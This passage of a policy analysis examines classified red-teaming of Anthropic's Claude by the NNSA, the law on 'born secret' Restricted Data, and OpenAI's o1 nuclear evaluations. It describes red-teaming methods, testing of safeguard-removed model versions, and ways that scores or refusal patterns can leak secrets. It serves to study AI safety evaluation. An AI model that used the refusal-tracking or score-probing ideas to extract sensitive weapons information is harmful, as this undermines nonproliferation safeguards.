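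The clearest sign of a shortfall in the rapid testing Biden ordered comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. In December 2025, about ten months after NNSA's testing capability was due, the fund began a $28.4 million project for the agency. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes limited AI infrastructure that "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats".

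The description suggests that NNSA's capability was unfinished, though an agency seeking money has reason to stress what it lacks, and NNSA may have had a slower or smaller system that worked. The project also pays for wildfire monitoring and a tool for radiological emergencies, and the fund doesn't specify how much goes to AI.

On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, for secret information, including Restricted Data. Such a system might be able to host classified model tests, but NNSA presented it as part of its general digital modernization.

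The Department of Energy says on its website that it leads the government's evaluations of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. No public record shows whether it met the February or April deadline, which model it evaluated first under the memorandum, whether it fine-tuned any model, or how long an evaluation took. There is also no public confirmation that the roadmap and pilot project for chemical and biological tests exist.

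The department has not published its first yearly assessment or confirmed that it sent one to the President. This is weak evidence that the department did not complete it, since the assessment could well be classified and Biden had not asked for a public version. A second assessment would have been due by July 2026, but Trump replaced NSM-25 in June, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

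## Classified red-teaming of Anthropic's Claude

NNSA specialists had been questioning Anthropic's Claude in a secure environment for six months when President Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. Anthropic made the work public three weeks after the signing. Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in its own public image.

### The models, the dates and the testers

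NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. According to Axios, the pilot program was due to run through February 2025 and also let NNSA test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, but it referred only to "Claude models", so it is unclear which newer versions NNSA had tested.

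Anthropic has given two starting dates for its work with NNSA. Its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models' abilities and safety tests, date a "formal partnership" to February 2024, but the company told Axios that red-teaming began in April 2024. Both dates can be right if the two sides agreed in February and spent two months preparing. That is plausible, because Claude 3 Sonnet was not yet public in February and someone had to install it on a classified system.

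The August 2025 announcement confusingly dates Anthropic's partnership with NNSA to "last April". This must mean April 2024, since the announcement also describes a year of red-teaming before the two sides began work on safeguards. The company was probably dating the partnership from the first tests.

Anthropic says NNSA staff did the red-teaming, and thanks the national laboratories for their part in the wider collaboration. It doesn't say how many people took part, which laboratories they came from or how many hours they spent with the model. These details matter because an afternoon of testing by each of a few specialists would be much weaker evidence than testing by a full-time team.

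Wendin Smith, who led NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test whether AI could "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". The phrase is close to the wording of the 2023 executive order and suggests that the testers were looking at what Claude could write rather than measuring uplift.

### A company's model in a Top Secret cloud

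Amazon already had a classified computer system, so Anthropic did not have to build one for the tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the classified work of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to a 2013 partnership with the intelligence agencies, after which it built secure systems for them and won contracts to hold classified and top secret data. Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024.

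Anthropic used its partnership with AWS to prepare Claude for government use, Axios reported. The company believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has described the installation in detail, but the general method is well understood:

1. The company supplies a copy of the model's weights and the software that runs it.
2. People with clearances load the copy onto servers cut off from the public internet.
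3. Testers send their questions from inside the secure system, and the answers stay there.

Anthropic therefore can't monitor these conversations as it can monitor public use of Claude, and it learns about a worrying answer only if NNSA reports it. Each new version of Claude also has to be copied onto the classified system, so that system can fall behind the public product. If a safeguard normally runs separately from the model, someone has to install that too, or the testers will be examining something different from what the public uses.

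A system approved for Top Secret information may still not be approved for nuclear weapons secrets, which are classed as Restricted Data. Top Secret is a classification level based on how much damage a disclosure could do, while Restricted Data has its own access rules. If the 2024 system was not approved for Restricted Data, testers would have had to keep such data out of their questions, and any answer containing a weapons secret would have put Restricted Data on a system not approved to hold it.

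### The 2026 cloud for Restricted Data

The cloud that NNSA announced on 30 June 2026 addresses part of this problem. AWS helped build this one too, and NNSA describes it as the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process Secret/Restricted Data. It connects laboratories, production plants and other sites that previously used separate systems. Staff can use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

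Earlier cloud systems may have had narrower permission, which the phrase "enterprise authorization" doesn't rule out. NNSA may have approved a smaller system for the Claude tests alone, or its staff may have compared Claude's answers with secret documents on a different computer. The announcement is therefore a reason to question whether the 2024 tests used Restricted Data directly, but it doesn't show that they didn't.

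The new system is approved for Secret information, a level below the Top Secret environment where Claude ran. Its first AI work is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The announcement does not mention testing companies' models, but if NNSA also used the cloud for that, weapons specialists at several laboratories could prompt the same copy of a model and share what they found.

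### What NNSA passes back

According to its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic doesn't run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations. NNSA evaluates the models and gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, but says it uses them to develop safety measures with the agency.

The cards don't define "high-level metrics". NNSA might, for example, tell Anthropic that a new model gave concerning answers to 12 of 100 questions on one broad subject, compared with 5 for the previous model. Anthropic would know that the model had got worse in that area, but not which answers were dangerous or why. It could not correct the 12 answers, but it could make Claude refuse more questions on the whole subject, which would make Claude somewhat less useful to students and reactor engineers.

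Anthropic could publish more in the biological section of the same card because it had the results. It gave groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times, below the limit of 2.8 times under which it considered the risk acceptable. Readers can question the limit or the method because both were published, whereas the nuclear section is one paragraph with no scores or threshold.

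That paragraph has hardly changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, omits a repeated "internally". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, then changes only "U.S." to "US". The stable wording may reflect a stable arrangement, or Anthropic may simply have copied the paragraph from one card to the next. The paragraph refers to testing "our AI models" in general, so its appearance in the Opus 4.6 card is not evidence that NNSA had tested Opus 4.6.

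Later in 2026, Anthropic began describing its danger thresholds differently. The Opus 4.6 card uses "CBRN-4" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists chemical and biological weapons among the subjects of its policy evaluations, but not nuclear weapons. By October, Anthropic (2026) was using the names CB-1 and CB-2, which omit radiological and nuclear, in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub.

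The new threshold names are weak evidence about whether NNSA's testing continued. Anthropic already relied on partners for nuclear assessments when the names still included the word "nuclear," so it may have changed them to match the tests it runs itself. The Hub's summaries cover only selected evaluations and refer readers to the full cards, so they do not establish that nuclear testing had stopped.

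### What outsiders can infer without results

No results of NNSA's tests of Claude are public. NNSA and Anthropic both confirm that the tests took place, and Anthropic says they lasted at least a year and informed the list of nuclear risk indicators that NNSA then gave the company. These details reveal very little about how dangerous Claude was.

NNSA has no power to block a release, and a warning from it could have led to an unannounced change in the model or its safeguards, so Anthropic's continued releases don't show that NNSA found nothing serious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out the need for them after biological testing. That decision doesn't indicate a nuclear problem.

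The classifier that Anthropic later built with NNSA is equally ambiguous evidence of what the red-teaming found. Both parties would have wanted to monitor conversations about weapons if Claude had revealed weapons secrets, but they might also have wanted to do so as a precaution after a year of reassuring tests. The red-teaming could also have informed the list of indicators in ways that had little to do with Claude's answers, since testers learn to recognize suspicious questions by spending months writing them.

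Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that there was much to find. In Matthew Gault's article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025), Khlaaf argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a chatbot might recite a classified document, but it is weaker against the possibility that a model could work out something sensitive from published physics. NNSA's results might help settle the disagreement, but neither side can cite them.

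Anthropic told Axios in November 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. It may have shared them privately. In August 2025, the company said it would share its approach to building the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing the approach would help other companies copy the safeguard, but they would not learn from it what NNSA had found in Claude.

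### How the tests compare with NSM-25

The pilot began before NSM-25, so the memorandum's requirements did not apply to most of it. The comparison still shows which parts of Biden's plan NNSA had already tried with a company.

| Feature in NSM-25 | What is known about the Claude tests |
|---|---|
| Human-led red-teaming | NNSA staff did this for at least a year |
| Classified computing | Claude ran in a top secret environment |
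| A way to bring in companies' models | Anthropic used its partnership with AWS; the time needed for each model is not public |
| Use of Restricted Data | Not stated |
| Automated tests, regularly updated | The "metrics" suggest some kind of scoring, but a person or a program could have done it |
| Tests with and without modifications to the model | Not stated |
| First evaluation within 30 days of access | No dates for individual evaluations |
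| Findings that lead to corrective action | NNSA gave Anthropic guidance and a list of risk indicators |

The most important unknown is probably which version of Claude NNSA tested. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. If NNSA had only the public version, some of its findings may reflect Claude's refusals rather than its knowledge.

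Speed is the other weak point. The arrangement depended on Anthropic's relationship with one cloud provider, and NNSA could not assume that the next developer would have the same connection. This may explain why, in December 2025, well over a year after NNSA had begun testing Claude, the Technology Modernization Fund still described the agency's infrastructure as too limited for rapid evaluations.

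### Other companies' models and open-weight models

NNSA was interested in more than Claude from the start. Helena Fu testified about the agency's work with industry two months before the earliest date Anthropic gives for its partnership with NNSA, so she could have been referring to early work with Anthropic or to work with another company. The department's budget requests for 2025 and 2027 mentioned both open-source and proprietary models.

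These documents show that the department intended to test a range of models and that it has probably tested some besides Claude. They don't name a developer or give any results. The department could have gained access to OpenAI's models through AISI's agreement with the company.

Open-weight models are easier for NNSA to obtain, but a bad result would be harder to act on because their developers can't monitor people who run their own copies, the way Anthropic can monitor Claude's users.

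AI companies are also cooperating with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is meant to develop a shared understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, ways to evaluate them and possible safeguards. One of its examples is an attack on a facility that processes nuclear or radioactive material. Someone planning such an attack might need help with security systems or building layouts but no knowledge of bomb design, so a test based only on weapons secrets would miss this threat.

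### NNSA as tester and customer

NNSA's partnership with Anthropic also sought ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to an August 2025 Axios report. A week before Anthropic disclosed the red-teaming in November 2024, it launched a partnership with AWS and the data analysis company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Working with NNSA could help Anthropic show such customers that Claude could operate in a classified setting.

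The agency is also an enthusiastic user of AI. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and two of their supercomputers. They dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in Utah in May. NNSA said the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. It did not say whether the AI came from a commercial developer, so Aires Tide does not show that the agency depends on a company it tests.

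A weapons engineer using a model wants it to answer difficult technical questions correctly, but a proliferation specialist testing it would be alarmed if the public version did so. NNSA can manage this conflict by giving cleared staff a version with fewer restrictions. But if NNSA buys a model for its ability in nuclear physics, the agency has a reason not to treat that ability as a defect.

Testing a model and also using it has practical advantages. People who use a model every day learn where it makes mistakes and how to get better answers from it, which helps them draw out its full capabilities in tests. Companies are also more likely to share their model's weights with an agency that may become a customer. But officials who rely on a supplier may hesitate to report a problem if they could lose access to its product. There is no public evidence that this has happened with Claude, but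 because the results are secret, outsiders probably wouldn't find out if it had.

Amazon could also benefit, as both a supplier and an investor, if the government uses Claude more. Its subsidiary AWS provided Anthropic's access to classified computing and helped build NNSA's new cloud, and Amazon itself is a major investor in Anthropic. These ties do not give Amazon a say in how NNSA grades Claude's answers.

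Combining testing with use also means that a dispute over government purchasing can disrupt the tests. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). An agency can replace Claude with a competitor's chatbot, but testing that chatbot would not show whether Claude is dangerous.

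## Testing a model against secret knowledge

The law on Restricted Data limits what NNSA can tell Anthropic about Claude. It affects every step of testing a model for nuclear risk, from choosing the questions to reporting the score.

### Information that is "born secret"

Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act instead defines Restricted Data by subject, so a new fact about how a nuclear weapon works is Restricted Data as soon as someone discovers it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Zhang and Henderson write in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this applies even to an undergraduate's independent discovery. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work.

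The Energy Department's rules are narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the department's director of classification decides. The director can keep it secret only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and can't classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. Among other factors, the director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information so widely that calling it secret would make the classification system less credible. The rules presume that basic physics and chemistry and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open, and that detailed weapon designs are secret.

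Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people produce without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that such information is secret from birth. One possible reading is that private work that reproduces an existing government secret is already Restricted Data, and that only new information needs the Secretary's signature. The regulations do not say this explicitly.

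### The Progressive case

In February 1979, the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later, the department's general counsel called to say the article contained Restricted Data. An assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren (1979) recounts these events in his findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

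The editors had in effect asked the department to judge the article's accuracy. The department could not identify the passages to change without showing the editors where the secrets were, and when it sued, it let everyone know that the author, Howard Morland, had probably got something important right.

Morland said that all the information came from unclassified sources. The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find it and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that the core of the article had never appeared in print. It also argued more broadly that information from public sources can become secret when someone combines it. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers added that even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data, "classified at birth".

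Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained ideas that were vital to the hydrogen bomb and not public, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in the open literature. Even where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant ones and ask the right questions. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists.

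On 26 March, he issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no American court had blocked a publication in this way before. He reasoned that wrongly silencing a magazine would seriously harm press freedom, but that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

The secret became public that same year. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that revealed it. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also disclosed the secret. The government gave up the case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine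 published the article in November.

The appeal thus ended without a decision on whether the Act can stop a private person from publishing conclusions drawn from public sources. Warren's opinion is still the obvious place to look for an answer, but it does not bind other courts.

### Could a model's answer be born secret?

Morland collected scattered facts and worked out how they fit together, which language models also do well. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it built the answer entirely from public sources. If they are right, a model can produce a secret without seeing secret documents, which would weaken the objection to Anthropic's classifier that Khlaaf makes in Gault's article.

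The law fits a chatbot less well than a magazine. The regulations define a "person" as an individual, company, institution or government, so any liability would fall on the developer or the user, not the software. The Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to help a foreign country. That test is harder to apply to an AI company, which usually doesn't know what its chatbot will write, than to Morland's editors, who had read his article.

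Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own public warnings about nuclear risk could count as "reason to believe". They note that Warren seemed to take the editors' state of mind for granted once he had decided the information was harmful. This argument seems weak when a company tried to stop its model from giving the answer. It would also discourage testing, since a company that looked carefully for nuclear knowledge in its model would face more legal risk than one that never checked.

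Zhang and Henderson think a model's published weights could themselves be born secret if anyone who downloads them can retrieve weapons information. If a company keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. The department's rule on review before publication covers electronic data as well as documents, so read literally, it could apply to an open-weight model. But reviewers could not check a model as they check a manuscript, because nobody can read every answer it might give.

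Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use, because private conversations with officials work only for a handful of large companies. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on the same danger, which would leave the problem entirely to federal agencies. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), an analysis of legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, treats the Act as a precedent for the more ambitious step of classifying AI research itself.

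### The question and the answer key

Suppose NNSA writes a 100-question test. Question 37 asks why engineers prefer one way of solving a certain problem. Published authors have suggested three reasons, A, B and C. The real reason is B, and that fact is Restricted Data.

A single test question could be unclassified, since anyone who has followed the published debate might ask it. But a list of 100 questions that all have secret answers would show where the secrets are. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) similarly allows employees with access to secrets to collect public writing on nuclear weapons, but forbids them to limit the collection to items that contain classified information. NNSA could disguise its interests by adding harmless questions, though specialists would then spend time grading the answers to them.

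The whole list of questions may be classified even if no single question is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials can classify a large set of unclassified items when their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. They can't then mark parts of the set as unclassified, because the classification applies to the collection as a whole.

If the questions are secret, only people with the right clearance and a need to know can see them. The model's developer can't run the test on each new version, and outside researchers can't check whether the questions are ambiguous or cover the right subjects.

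The answer key is easier to classify because it marks B as correct. At a laboratory, a trained classifier would check the key against the department's classification guides. Withholding the key, even inside the government, leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. If the key wrongly lists C, a model that correctly answers B will be marked wrong and look safer than it is.

If the guides don't cover an unexpected answer, the director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance applies and, if it doesn't, a total of 90 days to decide whether the information is secret. Until the director decides, staff must protect the answer as at least Secret Restricted Data. NSM-25 gave the department only 30 days for its initial evaluation of a model, so classifying one answer could take longer than the time allowed for the evaluation.

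### The model's answer

The model answers B and gives a plausible explanation. If it runs inside a secure facility, as Claude did in NNSA's tests, the transcript stays there. Staff must protect the transcript at the highest level it might require, and a person trained in classification must review it before it leaves the group that produced it or once it is 180 days old. If NNSA asks three versions of a model 100 questions ten times each, it will have 3,000 answers, which would take 500 hours to review at ten minutes each.

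If NNSA instead sends the question over the internet, the answer is already on the company's computers, and the company has a secret without knowing it. NNSA could ask the company to delete the answer, but that would show which answer mattered. In its no-comment policy, the department warns that cleaning one of its own computers after an employee has come across a secret document online may likewise be counterproductive, because it draws attention to the document.

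A model can also reveal a secret through separate answers that are each harmless. A trained classifier can classify the combination under what the regulations call classification by association. A tester who grades each answer separately could miss the secret, and so could a company that filters its chatbot's replies one at a time.

In NSM-25, the White House addressed a broader version of this problem. It told the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI analysis might affect decisions to declassify documents, saying that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data". For example, an official might black out one number in an old report and release the rest, judging that no reader could work out what was missing. An AI model might work it out by comparing the report with thousands of others.

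The White House wanted agencies to do this during regular policy updates, so the instruction had no deadline, and no results are public. The instruction suggests that short questions are a poor test of the most worrying ability. A better test might give the model a large collection of released documents and see what it can infer. But that test could produce a new secret from documents the government can no longer withdraw.

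### The grade

Marking the model's guess "correct" confirms a secret. A reader of answer 37 had three plausible explanations to choose from until the grade ruled out all but B.

A grade of "incorrect" also reveals information. If the model had answered A, the grade would have left only B and C, and grading one more attempt would have identified the correct answer. Warren's point about blind alleys applies here, because a weapons program saves time when it learns what not to try.

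The department's no-comment policy exists to prevent such confirmation. Employees with access to secrets must not confirm to uncleared people that information in public sources is classified or technically accurate. A comment is anything that would help an uncleared person find the information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. The policy covers publicly available material, so it may not strictly apply to a private test, but telling an uncleared company employee that B is right would still disclose Restricted Data.

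Staying silent only about the sensitive answers doesn't work either. If an official says that A and C are wrong and declines to comment on B, the listener can guess that B is right. The policy therefore recommends refusing to discuss whole subjects. This kind of silence helped give away the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

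The policy does let officials tell someone who submits a document for classification review what the review found, so a company could ask whether a transcript contains a secret. If the transcript consisted only of answer 37, however, a "yes" would reveal as much as a grade. A "yes" for a longer transcript would reveal less, because the company would be less able to tell which part was secret.

Only cleared staff are therefore likely to see the grades on individual questions, and the company can't check whether a fix corrected the answer that caused the concern.

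### The total score

A total score reveals less, but how much less depends on the score. Suppose the company knows the questions and its model's answers, and NNSA tells it that the model got 40 out of 100. The company has little reason to trust any particular answer. But if the score is 95, it can be fairly confident that B is right, along with most of the other answers. High scores, which are the most alarming results, are therefore also the most dangerous to share.

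Repeated tests can reveal individual grades. If the company submits the same answers again, changing only number 37 from A to B, and the score rises from 40 to 41, the company learns that B is the answer graded as correct. NNSA can make this harder by keeping the questions secret, running the model itself and limiting the number of tests. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, which hides the effect of any one change.

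NNSA could also report scores in broad bands, such as 40 to 59 and 60 to 79. But a model that improved from 41 to 58 would appear unchanged, while one that improved from 59 to 60 would appear to have moved up a band. A company deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards would want to know about the 17-point improvement.

### Feedback to the company

If NNSA tells the company only that the model's answers reveal too much about the general subject of question 37, the company could train the model to refuse questions on that subject.

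Every user can see those refusals. If the model discusses A and C but refuses whenever someone suggests B, it creates the same problem as the official who declines to comment on only one explanation. A user could find the secret by tracking what the model refuses to discuss. To prevent this, the company has to block a wider range of topics than the secret itself.

Giving a few company employees security clearances would allow more specific feedback. Those employees could see answer 37, understand why it was a problem and suggest a fix. They would also have to be trained in handling Restricted Data and have a need to know, and the no-comment policy would then apply to them. If they later saw the public chatbot give the same answer, they could not tell an uncleared colleague that it was correct. They might be able to request a change without giving the reason, but engineers would find it hard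 to fix the fault without a description of it.

Giving more people security clearances would reduce this problem but could divide the safety team, because only some members would be allowed to know the reason for a decision. NSM-25 acknowledged that the US AI industry depends heavily on people who came from abroad, and some of a company's best engineers may be unable to get clearance.

### A model trained on secrets

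Asking a model questions does not change its weights, so NNSA can question a copy without putting new secrets into it. If NNSA fine-tunes the copy on Restricted Data, however, the copy may answer a test question correctly because the fine-tuning taught it the answer.

The regulations treat anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter. A model that repeats its secret training data would probably qualify. An official can black out a paragraph of a secret document and release the rest, but nobody can reliably do the same with a model's weights, because what the model learns is spread across a huge number of them. Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but testers would first have to find them.

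The laboratory would therefore have to guard or destroy the whole file, and the developer of a proprietary model could not have it back. It would be simpler to let the model consult secret documents during a test without training on them. The transcripts would still be classified, but the weights would not change. The testers would learn somewhat less about what a determined group could do with further training, though fine-tuning on public material could supply much of the missing information.

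### Partial remedies

Outsiders can't check the reasons for a reassuring conclusion from NNSA. The regulations forbid officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders usually can't tell whether officials comply. In the *Progressive* case, even the evidence about whether the information was still secret became classified. MTSU reports that Warren answered the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read.

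Summary scores let outsiders compare models without seeing the test answers. But if NNSA reported only that the latest model did better than the last, the public would not know whether either model was dangerous, and could mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

NNSA could also write unclassified proxy questions, which require similar reasoning but have public answers. In place of question 37, it might use a published engineering problem of about the same difficulty. Companies and independent researchers could run such a test. To find out whether the proxy works, NNSA would have to give several models both the open and the secret tests and see whether the scores rise together. Publishing a close match might reveal which open problems resemble secret ones. The proxy would also become less reliable if its questions appeared online and new models learned the answers in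 training.

A list of warning signs written for people without security clearances, like the one NNSA gave Anthropic, lets a company look for dangerous conversations without knowing the classified information behind the list. But the list can't include any sign that is itself classified, so the company may miss the conversations that would most worry a weapons designer.

Cleared outside reviewers could examine the questions, answer key and grades and report whether the test was sound. Warren proposed a similar review earlier on the day he issued the injunction. The panel would have had two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. All five would have received clearances and reported on their progress in ten days. The plan needed both sides' consent.

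Warren got the idea of an out-of-court settlement from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned him that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies. Forty-seven years later, the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed outside assessors for the government's classified tests of AI and cyberattacks. It objected that the director of NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggested using federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The article acknowledged that this would take extra time and resources but considered the burden manageable.

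The proposal is harder to apply to nuclear tests. The three weapons laboratories are themselves federally funded research centers, and most of the people qualified to check NNSA's answer key work for NNSA or used to. Livermore could check grades given at Los Alamos, which would catch some mistakes, but NNSA oversees both labs. The public would also have to trust the reviewers' conclusions.

An easier improvement would be to publish the parts of a test report that contain no secrets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials are to put Restricted Data in a separate classified addendum when it is important to make as much as possible public. NNSA could probably say which version of a model it tested, whether anyone had removed the safeguards, and how many hours specialists spent testing it, without revealing anything about weapons. These details would let readers tell a serious test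 from a superficial one, although they would also give adversaries some idea of how thorough the testing was, and companies might object to the publicity.

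## Company tests that use only public information

A company without access to Restricted Data can still ask its model questions that have public answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this with o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes three tests of whether o1 could help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI concluded that the released version could not "meaningfully assist", but said that it had used no classified information and so could not assess certain steps in the process. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

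### How OpenAI tested o1

Nine nuclear and radiological specialists questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They first studied OpenAI's four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then held 42 free-form conversations with the model and rated how much each one would help someone create a weapon.

The final ratings were Low for 32 conversations and Medium for 10. Four had initially been rated High, but other experts lowered those ratings on review. OpenAI sent only conversations rated High or above for this review, so if an expert failed to see why an answer mattered and rated it Low, the procedure didn't call for anyone to check it again.

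The released version refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating, and OpenAI rated it Low overall. The Low rating depends partly on those refusals, since the experts had rated nearly a quarter of the conversations with the unprotected version as Medium.

The other two tests were multiple-choice. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, wrote the questions for both. One set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to proliferation. The other has 87 harder questions that require expert or hands-on knowledge, connections between fields, and calculations. OpenAI describes the second set as covering unclassified but potentially sensitive information.

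On the larger set, o1 beat GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, by 20%. On the harder set, it scored 70%, or about 61 of the 87 questions. The versions with and without refusal training scored similarly on that set, so refusals probably weren't hiding much of o1's knowledge.

OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, gives results on the same two question sets for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI did not repeat the expert conversations. Deep research scored 74% on the harder set, about three questions more than o1. That gain is too small to mean much, because the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way if the 87 questions are treated as a sample of the similar ones Hecla could have written. On the larger set, every model except GPT-4o scored about the same.

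### What a multiple-choice score measures

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. OpenAI doesn't give the number of options, but if each question had four, random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scored 70% might answer 60% of the questions without guessing and get a quarter of the rest right by chance.

Testers can collect answers in more than one way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common method in its chemistry tests, in which software gives the model a question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The model doesn't write a reply, so it can't refuse. If testers instead ask for a written answer, refusals can make a capable model appear to know less than it does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 biology questions in 2026, but 90% when the company counted refusals as correct answers.

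The o1 card lists ten topics for Hecla's harder questions, though it refers to nine. Only two, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are mainly about making a nuclear weapon. The others include radiological devices, theft, sabotage and evading detectors. OpenAI published no scores by topic. If the topics are about equal in size, a model could score 70% while missing every question on the two nuclear weapons topics.

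The card also gives no human score for either nuclear set, so a reader can't tell how 70% compares with what a graduate student or a working engineer would score. For a comparable set of biology questions in the same card, the median expert scored 57%, and the experts' most common answer was right 80% of the time.

### Why a high score does not show uplift

A multiple-choice question might ask which of four instruments detects neutrons. To answer it, a model has to recognize the correct option. Someone carrying out a project would have no list of options and would have to realize that the question matters, but could then look up the answer in a textbook. Even a perfect score on such questions would not show how much the model adds to a library or a search engine.

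A weapons project also requires many steps that depend on one another. A model that answers 90% of separate questions correctly could still mislead its user at the step that matters most, and a novice might not notice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly treats the chemistry scores as measures of knowledge that don't directly establish differences in the ability to misuse that knowledge.

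The nine nuclear specialists judged how helpful o1's answers seemed. Their ratings are more informative than a quiz score because the specialists could ask follow-up questions, but the ratings are still opinions about what someone else could do with the answers. They don't measure uplift either, because the specialists didn't compare people working with and without o1.

A low score can be more useful than a high one, because a model that failed basic nuclear engineering questions would probably be a poor assistant to a weapons program. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says more generally that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has one. Once o1 could answer 70% of the harder set, those questions no longer offered much reassurance, but they didn't show that o1 was dangerous either.

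### From a tracked risk to a research category

Soon after these tests, OpenAI changed how it treats the risk. Its first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked nuclear and radiological threats in the same category as chemical and biological ones. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025 and tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Nuclear and radiological risk became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but doesn't commit to measuring before each major release.

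A tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- AI could plausibly lead to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the relevant capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already cause the harm in the same way with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

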